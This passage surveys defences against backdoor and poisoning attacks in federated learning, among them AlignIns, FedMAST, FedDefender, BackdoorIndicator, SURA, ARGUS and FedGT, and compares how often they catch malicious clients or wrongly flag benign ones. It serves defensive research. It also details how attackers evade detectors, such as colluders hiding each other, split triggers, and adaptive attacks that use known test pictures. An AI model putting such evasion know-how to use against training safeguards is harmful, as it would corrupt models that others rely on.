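AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu published in 2025, compares the direction of each client's update with the overall direction of training. It also counts how often the signs of the update's most important entries match the majority sign across clients. It rejects clients whose alignment is unusually high or low. The signs may therefore expose an attacker whose update matches the general direction.

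This works well when honest clients send similar updates. In experiments by Abacha and colleagues, AlignIns reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.3% with IID data, but the average was 60.7% with non-IID data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it caught at least 95.8% of malicious clients even with non-IID data. Abacha and colleagues suggest that benign updates vary more when there are many classes, which makes a tight group of malicious updates easier to isolate.

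*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports a harder test, in which three of the ten clients in each round are malicious and their updates are designed to resemble benign ones. AlignIns accepted malicious updates more often than benign ones (54% versus 35%). So did Multi-Krum (57% versus 49%) against a different attack of this type with one malicious client per round.

### The honest majority and the number of attackers

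All these methods except FLTrust use the clients' own updates to determine what a normal update looks like. Krum and FLAME rely most directly on an honest majority, since a malicious majority would make them reject the honest clients.

Even when most clients are honest, malicious clients can be the majority in a given round. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round. Malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 15% of rounds, and the two are tied in another 21%. If 20 of the 100 are malicious, they outnumber honest ones in about 0.4% of rounds.

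Methods can also fail when fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Abacha and colleagues tested their own defence, FedSurrogate, with 20 clients and an increasing share of malicious ones. ASR stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

The clustering rule probably explains this. FedSurrogate needs a trusted group of at least 11 clients. With 45% of clients malicious, only 11 are honest, so all of them must be in the same group. At 35%, 13 are honest, so two can fall outside the group. More honest clients are likely to fall outside it when their data differ more.

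Some methods also require the expected number of attackers as an input. Krum, for example, cannot compute a score without a value for this number, $f$. The server can rarely determine it in advance, because clients come and go and take part at random, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLAB*.

The same problem affects ARIBA, a method that Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*. ARIBA cuts each update into small pieces, counts how many of a client's pieces are statistical outliers, and removes a preset number of clients with the highest counts. That number is a "generous" estimate of how many attackers there are, so ARIBA removes innocent clients whenever the estimate is too high.

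FLAB tries to avoid both the majority assumption and the need for an estimate by looking for a shared target label. The last layer of a classifier has one bias term per class, and a client's update to these terms gives away which label is most common in its training data. For each client, FLAB takes the lowest entry in this part of the update, which belongs to that label, and measures its distance from the median of the other entries:

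$$d_s = \left|\min(b_s) - \mathrm{median}(b_s \setminus \min(b_s))\right|$$

The method groups clients by the size of $d_s$, finds the most common label among the suspicious clients, and removes every update associated with that label. Wang and colleagues report that it still works when more than 80% of clients are malicious.

This rule assumes that the attackers share one target label, instead of assuming an honest majority. Colluders with several targets would violate that assumption. The rule could also remove the honest haulage firm when the target is "truck". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain every removed update is malicious.

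### Why the same benign clients keep failing

Non-IID data increase the distances between honest updates, lower their cosine similarity and can split them into several clusters. An honest client with unusual data may then look like an outlier whenever it takes part, so a detector can wrongly flag the same clients repeatedly.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports that its own defence, FedMAST, rejected some benign clients far more often than others. Across six experiments, five of the clients' datasets supplied only 6.5% of the benign updates but 33.2% of the benign updates that were rejected. The server rejected 69.2% of the updates from these datasets, compared with 13.5% of benign updates overall. A few clients therefore had most of their updates rejected, even though the overall false positive rate seems tolerable.

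Class imbalance did not explain why the server kept rejecting some benign clients. In a separate run with highly non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.3$), the five benign clients rejected most often failed the server's check 83% of the time. Their largest class made up 43.3% of their data on average, slightly less than the 45.9% across all clients. Adjusting the thresholds for clients with few classes would therefore probably not have helped.

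### Combining several signals

FedSurrogate and FedMAST, both from 2026, try to catch more attackers and reject fewer benign clients by combining signals.

FedSurrogate begins by choosing which parts of the network to examine. For each layer $\ell$ it computes the average cosine distance between the $N$ clients' updates to that layer:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\right)$$

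The server selects the five layers where clients' updates differ most, on the theory that a backdoor changes a few layers strongly and the rest very little. It clusters the clients using only those layers and provisionally trusts the largest cluster.

Next, the server scores how well each client's weights align with the average update and keeps a running average of the score across rounds. It uses this average to remove doubtful clients from the trusted group and to clear suspects whose odd result looks temporary. The paper is inconsistent about what a high score means. In the text, it is a sign of a benign client, but the algorithm clears suspects with low scores.

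Finally, FedSurrogate replaces the selected layers of each rejected client with those of the most similar trusted client. The repaired update enters the average with a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for a rescued client and 1 for a trusted one, so a client rejected by mistake still contributes.

With four malicious clients among 20, FedSurrogate detected 98.8% to 100% of them on all four datasets. It flagged about 1% of benign clients on the two simpler datasets and 2% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Abacha and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at particular layers, two of them designed against FedSurrogate. ASR stayed below 2.6%, but one of the attacks raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. All 20 clients took part in every round, so the server collected a history for each client much faster than it could by sampling a few clients per round from a large population.

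FedMAST measures 22 properties of each update, including its length, its angle to the round's average and the share of the change in the final layer. It then expresses each property $x$ as a distance from the round's median:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k} - \mathrm{med}(x_k)}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(x_k)}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical client lies from the median. A few extreme clients barely affect it.

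The server checks each client's update for extreme values within the round, unusual combinations of two properties, and differences from previously accepted updates. It normally rejects a client that fails at least two of these checks. It also keeps a separate score that adds up small changes that continue in the same direction across the rounds a client takes part in, and it can reject a client on this score alone. When a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each weight across the accepted clients instead of the average, and leaves the round out of its records.

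The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Across six attacks, FedMAST accepted between 0% and 7.7% of malicious updates and rejected between 4% and 24% of benign ones. The attack success rate averaged 0.9% to 2.6% over the last 100 rounds. Against one of the attacks, removing the separate drift score reduced the share of malicious updates caught from 99.7% to 29.6%.

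FedMAST had a considerable advantage in these runs because it started with records from 50 rounds known to be free of attacks. In a test where it had no such records and poisoning began in the first round, it accepted malicious updates for two rounds, and ASR reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 malicious updates that followed. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* doesn't test what happens when attackers change their identities, which would erase the history that FedMAST depends on. The false positive rates of the two defences aren't directly comparable, because one was measured with 20 permanent participants and the other with ten clients sampled from 100.

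### A low attack success rate is not correct identification

When Lian and colleagues added defences to their comparison of split and full triggers, they recorded the ASR and the share of malicious updates admitted. The table shows the runs in which all four malicious clients used the full trigger. Each cell lists the percentage of malicious updates admitted, then the ASR in per cent at the end of the attack.

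| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 92.0 | 100 / 94.4 | 100 / 87.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 9.4 |
| FLAME | 19.6 / 0.1 | 19.1 / 1.7 | 21.8 / 27.7 |
| FLTrust | 11.9 / 0.2 | 20.4 / 2.7 | 63.5 / 20.6 |
| Clipping with noise | 100 / 0.4 | 100 / 66.2 | 100 / 71.5 |

On CIFAR-10, FLTrust admitted almost three times as many malicious updates as FLAME, but its attack success rate (ASR) was lower. Clipping with noise admits every client's update, and it still stopped the backdoor on MNIST. A low ASR in such experiments therefore doesn't show whether the server could identify the malicious clients.

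Most of the updates that Multi-Krum removed were benign, although it looks like the best detector in the table because it admitted only 3% to 5% of malicious updates across the CIFAR-10 runs. It was set to remove two of the ten updates in every round, but most rounds contained no malicious client. Over 200 rounds it removed 400 updates, while the four attackers submitted only about 80. Roughly 320 of the removed updates, or 80%, therefore came from benign clients. That is about 17% of all benign updates, which is the false positive rate.

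The sampling also helped Multi-Krum, because attackers were seldom in the same round and so rarely formed the tight group of colluders that defeats Krum in the worked example. According to Lian and colleagues, the BackFed benchmark similarly attributes the weakness of split-trigger attacks under random sampling to the loss of synchronised participation. Multi-Krum might do much worse if four attackers took part in every round.

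The experiments by Abacha and colleagues show the same mismatch between detection and ASR. Each cell in the CIFAR-10 results below gives the percentage of malicious clients caught, the percentage of benign clients flagged, and the ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Full trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 62.0 / 42.1 / 70.4 | 58.0 / 39.9 / 5.7 |
| FLAME | 99.8 / 31.9 / 1.9 | 99.8 / 31.9 / 2.1 |
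| AlignIns | 33.5 / 40.3 / 87.8 | 35.0 / 42.2 / 1.0 |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8 / 9.1 / 1.6 | 99.5 / 5.2 / 1.7 |

AlignIns was about equally bad at identifying malicious clients in both attacks, and flagged a larger share of benign clients than of malicious ones. Yet its ASR was 87.8% with the full trigger and 1.0% with the split trigger. The split attack was also weaker without a defence, with an ASR of 46.4% compared with 99.8% for the full trigger. A paper that reported only the split-trigger ASR would make AlignIns look like the best of the four.

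A detector can also catch most malicious updates without stopping the backdoor. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tested FLAME against a split trigger, with four malicious clients among the ten in every round. FLAME rejected 84% of malicious updates and 18% of benign ones, yet ASR averaged 89.5% over the last 100 rounds. On average it accepted about 0.6 malicious and 4.9 benign updates per round, so about 11% of the accepted updates were malicious. In BackFed's undefended runs, a malicious share of 10% was enough to implant a backdoor.

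## Picking out malicious clients by testing their models

The server can reconstruct a client's model by adding the client's update to the global model, then run it on any input. The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can't test for the backdoor directly by, for example, adding a yellow square to a picture of a cat and checking which models classify it as a truck. But learning a backdoor may also change how a model responds to other inputs, and those changes could reveal a malicious client even when the length and direction of its update look ordinary.

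### How FedDefender names a suspect

FedDefender takes its test from *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), a debugging tool for finding clients with faulty data, such as a hospital whose inexperienced staff had mislabelled chest X-rays. FedDebug's server has no images of its own, so it generates random-noise images and compares how the clients' models respond to them.

For each noise image $x$, the server records the set $A_k(x)$ of neurons that are active in client $k$'s model, meaning that their output exceeds a threshold. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the other models. The suspect is the client whose absence gives the highest count:

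$$s(x) = \arg\max_k \Big|\bigcap_{j \neq k} A_j(x)\Big|$$

Suppose 19 honest models have 200 active neurons in common, and one malicious model leaves 30 of these inactive. All 20 models then share 170 active neurons. Leaving out the malicious client raises the count to 200. Leaving out an honest client raises it only by the number of neurons inactive only in that client's model, which is probably small.

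In FedDefender, Gill and colleagues repeat this test on at least 100 random inputs. Each client gets a confidence score $c_k$, the share of inputs on which it was the suspect. If the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the server sets the client's number of training examples to zero, which removes the client from the average. A client that was the suspect at least once but scored below the threshold stays in the average with a reduced number of examples, $(1-c_k)\,n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number that any client reported.

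The paper's illustration has ten clients, 100 inputs and a threshold of 0.5. Client 3 is the suspect on 60 inputs, and clients 1 and 7 on 20 each. The server excludes client 3 because its score of 0.6 is above the threshold. Clients 1 and 7 score 0.2, so the server counts each as if it had 80% of the smallest reported number of examples. The other seven keep their full weight.

Gill and colleagues tested FedDefender with 20 and 30 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, dividing the data among the clients at random. In each round, one malicious client pasted a 4×4 square onto its training images and overstated its number of examples twentyfold. Norm clipping failed to stop the attack, but FedDefender reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 10% over 14 rounds without lowering clean accuracy. An ASR of 10% may mean that no backdoor remained, if the test images included the target class,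 because about a tenth of them would then belong to that class anyway.

FedDefender stopped the attack only when it excluded the suspect completely. This is a little surprising, because the milder penalty should cancel a twentyfold overstatement, and the attack had failed when nothing was overstated. The two experiments used different datasets, which may explain the discrepancy.

The FedDefender paper also reports a test with 20 clients and no attacker, which produced hardly any false positives and about the same accuracy as FedAvg. But excluding one of 20 clients with interchangeable data would barely change the accuracy, so similar accuracy cannot show how often FedDefender wrongly flags honest clients.

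### Why FedDefender cannot name several attackers

The server picks exactly one suspect per input, so the clients' confidence scores add up to 1 and no two clients can both score above 0.5. If three colluders look equally suspicious, each scores about 0.33 and none is excluded. With 20 clients who hold equal amounts of data, the milder penalty would leave the three with about 10.5% of the total weight, compared with 15% under plain averaging. BackFed's runs showed that this can still be enough to implant a backdoor.

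In general, fewer than $1/\theta$ clients can score above a threshold $\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.3 would let the server exclude three clients at once, but five equally suspicious colluders would score only 0.2 each. A low threshold also puts honest clients at risk of exclusion, because the server names a suspect for every input even when a round contains no attacker. All 100 accusations then fall on honest clients, and the haulage firm could easily collect 30 of them if its data are the most unusual.

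The server can instead remove the top suspect and run the test again. Gill and colleagues did this in FedDebug, with up to seven faulty clients among 30 or 50, and reached an average accuracy of 90.3%. With seven faulty clients among 30 and a ResNet-50 network, accuracy was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on a handwriting dataset. However, the leave-one-out step always produces a suspect, so a server that does not know how many attackers there are also needs a rule for when to stop.

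Colluders could also hide each other from this test. Suppose two malicious models leave the same 30 neurons inactive. Leaving out either one does not raise the count by 30, because the other is still in the group. Neither colluder looks unusual, and the server may name an honest client instead. The faulty clients in FedDebug had arbitrarily changed labels, so they probably had less in common than colluders who train on the same trigger and target.

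They were also easier to find than a typical backdoored client, because all of their labels were wrong, while a backdoored client usually labels its ordinary pictures correctly. When a lone faulty client had only 40% wrong labels, FedDebug's accuracy fell from 100% to about 58% with one type of network and 87.5% with another.

### Planting a harmless backdoor

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) tests each client's model separately against a fixed threshold, so it can flag any number of clients. The method relies on the fact that one backdoor can prolong another. Li and Dai trained a CIFAR-10 model to misclassify cars in front of vertically striped walls, then stopped training it on that backdoor. The backdoor faded quickly under ordinary training, but it lasted much longer if they then planted a different backdoor with the same target label.

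They attribute this to both backdoors attaching a label to pictures unlike the usual examples of that class. Ordinary training gradually erases such associations, while a second backdoor helps preserve them. They caution that this may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

The server uses the effect by planting a harmless backdoor of its own in each round:

1. It collects pictures unlike the clients' data, such as handwritten letters when the model classifies animals and vehicles, and gives each one a random label from the model's classes.
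2. It trains the global model on these pictures, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, and sends the result to the clients.
3. When a client's model comes back, the server calculates, for each class, the share of these pictures that the model still assigns to their planted label.
4. If the highest share reaches a set threshold, the server rejects the update and takes that class as the attacker's likely target label.

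A client that trains only on ordinary photographs should erase most of the planted labels, but one that trains on yellow squares labelled "truck" should preserve the "truck" labels planted on letters. The test therefore suggests which client is malicious and which label it targets, but does not reveal the trigger.

Li and Dai used CIFAR-10 with strongly non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.2$) and 100 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, and one of them was malicious in the main tests. Across three ways of training the backdoor, four types of trigger and three starting points, BackdoorIndicator detected between 44% and 99% of malicious updates, averaging about 77%. The final ASR was between 0% and 34%, compared with 38% to 94% without a defence.

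FLAME caught at most 2.4% of malicious updates in the same runs, although it caught almost all malicious updates in the tests by Abacha and colleagues. Its detection rate depends heavily on how the attacker trains. In a separate test by Li and Dai, changing only the attacker's learning rate reduced it from 100% to zero.

BackdoorIndicator also rejected between 15% and 41% of benign updates, about 25% on average. Each round had nine benign clients and one malicious client, so roughly three of every four rejected updates were benign.

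According to *Coward* (2025), a likely reason is that neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar pictures to arbitrary classes with high confidence, so a model may classify many of the handwritten letters as "truck" without containing a backdoor. The haulage firm's model seems especially likely to do this, since most of its training pictures are trucks.

### Comparing how models group pictures

In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the server has a small set of clean test data. It runs each client's model on 100 pictures per class and measures the cosine distance between the model's outputs for every pair of pictures. The resulting table shows which pictures the model treats as alike. The distance should be small for two cats and large for a cat and a truck.

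The server then measures how much the clients' tables differ, using one minus the correlation between them. This gives a distance between any two clients. Finally, it calculates a local outlier factor for each client $i$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(i) = \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{\rho_j}{\rho_i}$$

Here $N_i$ contains the nearest neighbours of client $i$, and $\rho_i$ measures how densely other clients surround it. A client in the middle of a dense group scores about 1, while one whose neighbours are much closer to other clients than to it scores higher. The server removes any client that scores above 1.5.

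The server repeats the calculation with the remaining clients until no client's score exceeds the threshold. Removing the most obvious attackers helps to expose the others, because honest clients replace the removed attackers as their neighbours. When clients' data differ or there are many attackers, the server can also use the scores of the clients furthest from the rest to lower the threshold.

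Malicious clients can't protect themselves simply by resembling each other. Each client's neighbourhood covers half of the clients under examination, so with ten clients, each has five neighbours. If four of the ten are malicious, each of them has at most three malicious neighbours and at least two honest ones. This holds only if most clients are honest, which Zhang and colleagues assume.

The experiments used three image datasets and two text datasets, with zero to four malicious clients among ten. On non-IID data, the average false positive rate was 1.6% and the average false negative rate was 0.6%. The detector made no errors against a backdoor that needed no added trigger or an attack that kept malicious updates close to benign ones. When four of the ten clients were malicious throughout the attack, the attack success rate was at most 4.9% on all five datasets.

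These conditions were fairly favourable to the method. The non-IID data were only mildly skewed ($\alpha = 0.9$). On the image datasets, the malicious clients trained for twice as many passes as the honest ones, which probably made their models easier to tell apart from honest models. The method also uses early rounds, which the researchers expect to be free of attacks, to learn how far apart honest clients normally are.

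### Ten clean pictures

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes SURA, a detector that uses much less data. The server slightly damages a copy of each client's model and observes how much worse the copy performs.

The server starts with a blend of 90% of the client's update and 10% of the average update. It then takes 12 training steps that increase the model's loss (its error) on ten clean, labelled pictures. The increase in loss is the client's response. The client's score is how far this response lies above the round's median, scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) as in FedMAST. The server rejects every client with a score above 2.03, a threshold that Kim and colleagues set using earlier runs without attackers. Unlike FedDefender's scores, these do not have to add up to a fixed total. For example, if the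 median response is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, four colluders with responses of 1.5 all score 3.4, and the server rejects all four. However, SURA never rejects a client whose response is at or below the median, so it too depends on an honest majority.

The 12 steps also change the batch-normalisation statistics. Kim and colleagues restore the original statistics before measuring the final loss, so that differences between clients reflect only their weights. In a test at equal false positive rates, restoring the statistics reduced the ASR from 29.0% to 0.8%.

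The main experiment on SURA used CIFAR-100 and very skewed data ($\alpha = 0.1$). All 20 clients took part in every round, and four were malicious. Across six attacks, SURA caught 95.2% of malicious updates and rejected 1.65% of benign ones. The table shows the ASR in per cent after 100 rounds for two of these attacks and the average over all six.

| Defence | Clean server pictures | Full trigger | Split trigger | Average of six attacks |
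|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| FLTrust | 500 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 92.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 81.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| AlignIns | 0 | 33.7 | 0.7 | 11.5 |
| SURA | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

AlignIns did much better against the split trigger than against the full one, as it did in the experiments by Abacha and colleagues. Its result against the full trigger varied greatly between runs, as did FoolsGold's results against both triggers.

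The ten pictures cover at most ten of the 100 classes, but the choice of pictures made little difference: three other random sets gave an average ASR between 0.4% and 1.0%. The network and dataset mattered more. When Kim and colleagues applied SURA to CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 network without adjusting its settings, the average ASR was 26.1%. An earlier detector of the same kind did worse there, at 48.7%, even though it had 500 pictures.

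### When neighbours check each other

In decentralised learning, participants train a model together without a server. Each participant, or node, sends its model to a few neighbours and averages the models it receives. No one sees every update, so each node has few models to compare.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a method in which neighbours share their findings instead. When a node receives a model, it uses a form of trigger inversion to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign the node's own pictures to a single class. If it finds one, it requests the findings of the sender's other neighbours on the same model, and rejects the model only if enough of them report a similar pattern.

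The comparison helps because a real trigger is in the model, so different neighbours should recover roughly the same pattern. A false alarm depends more on the data of the node that raised it. The haulage firm's model may be strongly biased towards "truck", but two neighbours that search it for a trigger will probably find unrelated patterns.

Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, each connected to three others. One to five of the nodes were malicious, and these vouched for each other and sent random patterns to make honest nodes look malicious. ARGUS caught 81% to 84% of malicious updates and rejected 0.5% to 4.6% of benign ones. The attack success rate stayed at or below 6.5%.

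Without the neighbours' confirmation, the search produced far too many false alarms. On strongly non-IID data, nodes using only their own search rejected over 80% of all updates. With confirmation, they rejected 14%, about the same as an ideal defence given the identities of the malicious nodes in advance. Confirmation worked less well on the handwriting dataset, where ARGUS still rejected 27% to 40% of benign updates, although clean accuracy remained high.

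ARGUS also needs enough honest witnesses. When four of eight fully connected nodes were malicious, it required three confirmations and caught only 16.4% of malicious updates. Another test used a ring of 16 nodes with two adjacent malicious nodes. Their two honest neighbours had no honest witnesses, and the attack success rate reached 48.5% in both neighbours, compared with an average of 5.7% in the other honest nodes.

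A node permanently ignores a neighbour it has repeatedly rejected. That neighbour is not necessarily malicious, because it may be an honest node that has already picked up the backdoor from another node. Biswas and colleagues accept this because such a node would keep spreading the backdoor.

### What these tests depend on

The server-based tests use inputs without the trigger, so they can detect a backdoor only through its side effects, which may be weak. In one of Li and Dai's experiments, the attacker used a training method designed to make the backdoor last longer, and BackdoorIndicator caught only 16.8% of the attacker's updates. ARGUS looks for the trigger itself, but only for small patterns added to a picture. Biswas and colleagues note that it does not cover backdoors that respond to natural features, such as the striped wall behind a car.

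Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows their method must choose between a model that behaves like the benign ones, which will have little effect on the global model, and one with a strong backdoor, which will stand out. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a strong backdoor can still pass a particular test if the attacker knows what the test contains. Their adaptive attacks achieved an ASR below 1% when the attacker did not know the server's ten pictures, but 94.9% when the attacker had the exact pictures and could adjust both the direction and size of its updates. Keeping the test pictures secret therefore matters, and replacing them regularly would probably be wise.

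Benign models also respond differently from each other because their data differ. False positive rates depend on more than the degree of skew. BackdoorIndicator rejected about 25% of benign updates at $\alpha = 0.2$, while SURA rejected 1.65% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the data are more skewed. The two experiments used different datasets and numbers of clients, and SURA's threshold came from attack-free runs. A server that cannot arrange such runs would have to guess the threshold.

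The time needed to test every model varies greatly. FedDebug needed about 2.1% of a round's training time to find one faulty client, and SURA made a round about 16% longer. Zhang and colleagues' detector took between two and nine seconds per round with ten clients. On the slowest task, doubling the number of clients raised the time from nine seconds to between 20 and 30. ARGUS made rounds 3.7 to 9 times as long, because each node searches for a trigger for every class in every model it receives.

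All these methods require someone to run each client's model separately, which a server cannot do under secure aggregation.

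## Finding malicious clients when individual updates are hidden

Updates can leak private data, so secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. This also hides the individual updates that most detectors need. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) looks for malicious clients by testing the summed updates of small, overlapping groups.

### What the server still sees

A common form of secure aggregation hides updates behind random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), client $i$ sends

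$$u_i = [Q\,\Delta_i] + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share. Multiplying by $Q = 10^6$ and rounding turns the update into whole numbers.

Suppose three clients want to change one weight by 5, -2 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 830, clients 1 and 3 share 417, and clients 2 and 3 share 96. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so the clients send 1252, -736 and -509. None of these numbers reveals the client's real value, but the masks cancel when the numbers are added, leaving the correct total of 7. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the protocol lets the remaining clients reconstruct them together.

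In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), each client's masked message hides its weight in the average as well as its update. So a server using this protocol would probably not notice a client that overstated its number of examples, as the attacker did in the FedDefender experiments.

Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the distance between two updates, run one client's model or check the length of an update in order to clip it. It can test the total for a backdoor, but if it finds one, it can't tell which participants added it.

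Some protocols use cryptography to recover part of the missing information. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe one from 2021 that reveals the distances between updates to the server so that it can run Multi-Krum. They note that these distances might leak information. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes another, PEAR, which computes similarities between encrypted updates. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is still unclear whether robust aggregation rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods, which mainly compute sums.

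### Pooled tests

Group testing began in the 1940s, when Dorfman proposed it for a large blood-testing programme (*Strongly separable matrices for nonadaptive combinatorial group testing*, 2020). A laboratory tests a mixture of several people's blood. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive result means that at least one person is infected. If one person in 100 is infected, testing ten pools of ten and then each person in the positive pool takes 20 tests instead of 100.

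A server using secure aggregation can test a group of clients together, but it can't then test them individually, because that would expose their updates. It has to put each client in several groups and work out which clients are malicious from the pattern of results.

Suppose there are six clients, A to F, and four groups:

- group 1 contains A, B and C;
- group 2 contains A, D and E;
- group 3 contains B, D and F;
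- group 4 contains C, E and F.

Each client belongs to a different pair of groups. If the tests make no errors, one or two attackers can produce the following results.

| Groups that test positive | Lone attacker who fits | Pairs of attackers who fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | none |
| 1, 3 | B | none |
| 1, 4 | C | none |
| 2, 3 | D | none |
| 2, 4 | E | none |
| 3, 4 | F | none |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | A and B, A and D, B and D |
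| 1, 2, 4 | none | A and C, A and E, C and E |
| 1, 3, 4 | none | B and C, B and F, C and F |
| 2, 3, 4 | none | D and E, D and F, E and F |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | A and F, B and E, C and D |

The server can always identify a lone attacker, but it can never identify two with certainty, even if it knows there are exactly two, because each possible result fits three different pairs. In the terminology of *Group Testing* (2019), this layout is 1-separable but not 2-separable, where $k$-separable means that every set of $k$ attackers gives a different result.

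If the server doesn't know how many attackers there are, even more sets of clients fit the test results. Positive results in groups 1, 2 and 3 could also mean that A, B and D are all malicious. If all four groups test positive, 41 of the 64 possible sets fit.

The simplest way to interpret the results is to treat every client in a negative group as honest and all other clients as malicious. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) calls this rule COMP and notes that, with error-free tests, it never misses a malicious client but may flag honest ones. If A and B are malicious, COMP also wrongly flags D.

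Test errors add to the uncertainty. Suppose each client has a one-in-six chance of being malicious, and each test independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. If only groups 1 and 2 test positive, A has about a 96% chance of being malicious, and no other client has more than a 3% chance. But if group 3 also tests positive by mistake, the server can't tell the error from a second attacker, and the probability falls to 60% for A and rises to 60% for B and D.

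### How FedGT identifies clients

FedGT applies the same idea to larger groups, with a decoder that allows for test errors:

1. The server chooses a layout of groups in advance, using an error-correcting code. Such codes are useful here because their designers arrange overlapping checks so that the pattern of failed checks indicates where the errors are.
2. The clients in each group run secure aggregation, and the server receives one combined model per group.
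3. The server tests each combined model on a small set of clean data. It clusters the groups by their test performance and by the weights in the model's last layer. It then labels the best-performing cluster negative and all other groups positive.
4. From the number of negative groups, the server estimates how many clients are malicious.
5. A decoder uses the results $t$ to compute a score for each client.
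6. The server excludes the clients it flags and continues training with the rest, still under secure aggregation.

The score for client $i$ is

$$L_i = \log \frac{\Pr(t \mid \text{client } i \text{ is benign})}{\Pr(t \mid \text{client } i \text{ is malicious})}$$

so a low score is evidence that the client is malicious. FedGT has two ways to use the scores. The count rule flags as many clients as the server estimates are malicious, starting with the lowest score. The threshold rule flags every client below a cut-off. In the six-client example, when groups 1, 2 and 3 test positive, A, B and D have the same score. The count rule would have to choose two of them arbitrarily, and the threshold rule would flag all three or none.

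Step 3 is less reliable when there are many attackers. It compares the groups with each other, so it always labels at least one group negative, even if every group contains an attacker. Attackers in a group wrongly labelled negative then look less suspicious. In the six-client layout, two randomly placed attackers contaminate all four groups 20% of the time.

### How well FedGT works

Xhemrishi and colleagues mainly tested FedGT with 15 clients, up to five of them malicious, in eight overlapping groups of four. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images. All clients took part in every round, but the server ran the group test only once, in the first or fifth round. In the targeted attacks, which used no trigger, the malicious clients labelled every example of one class as another, such as horses as deer or melanomas as harmless moles.

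Eight yes-or-no tests have 256 possible outcomes, but there are 455 ways to choose three attackers from 15 clients, so no layout of eight tests could identify every set of three with certainty.

The table shows results from the preprint *FedGT* (2023). The first number in each cell is the percentage of images from the attacked class that the model assigned to the attackers' chosen label. The second is the model's accuracy, averaged over classes for the skin lesion images. RFA is a robust aggregation method that works under secure aggregation by approximating a kind of median, but it doesn't identify malicious clients.

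| Defence | CIFAR-10, three attackers | CIFAR-10, five attackers | Skin lesions, five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 / 80.1 | 38.4 / 78.1 | 38.7 / 60.3 |
| RFA | 11.1 / 81.0 | 25.2 / 79.7 | 38.5 / 61.7 |
| FedGT, count rule | 4.3 / 80.8 | 18.6 / 79.5 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| FedGT, threshold rule | 4.9 / 79.0 | 5.3 / 76.5 | 17.7 / 54.9 |
| Exclude the true attackers | 3.6 / 81.1 | 3.7 / 80.5 | 20.0 / 61.0 |

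On the skin lesions, the threshold rule reduced the misclassifications more than excluding exactly the true attackers did. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT also removed benign clients whose unusual data biased the model towards one label. Removing those clients lowered accuracy by about six points. A server using FedGT might also exclude the haulage firm, because its unusual data could bias the model in the same way.

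Robust aggregation sometimes did better than FedGT. RFA did better on CIFAR-10 when five attackers shifted all labels to damage the model in general. Multi-Krum did better against the targeted attack on MNIST with three or more attackers, but did very poorly on CIFAR-10. The researchers gave Multi-Krum the true number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know.

For these experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues report only the average of misdetections and false alarms, each divided by the total number of clients. For the targeted attacks, this average was 8.1% to 8.8% under the count rule and 10.5% to 19.8% under the threshold rule, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.8% and 13.8%, which correspond to about 2.6 and 4.1 misclassified clients out of 15.

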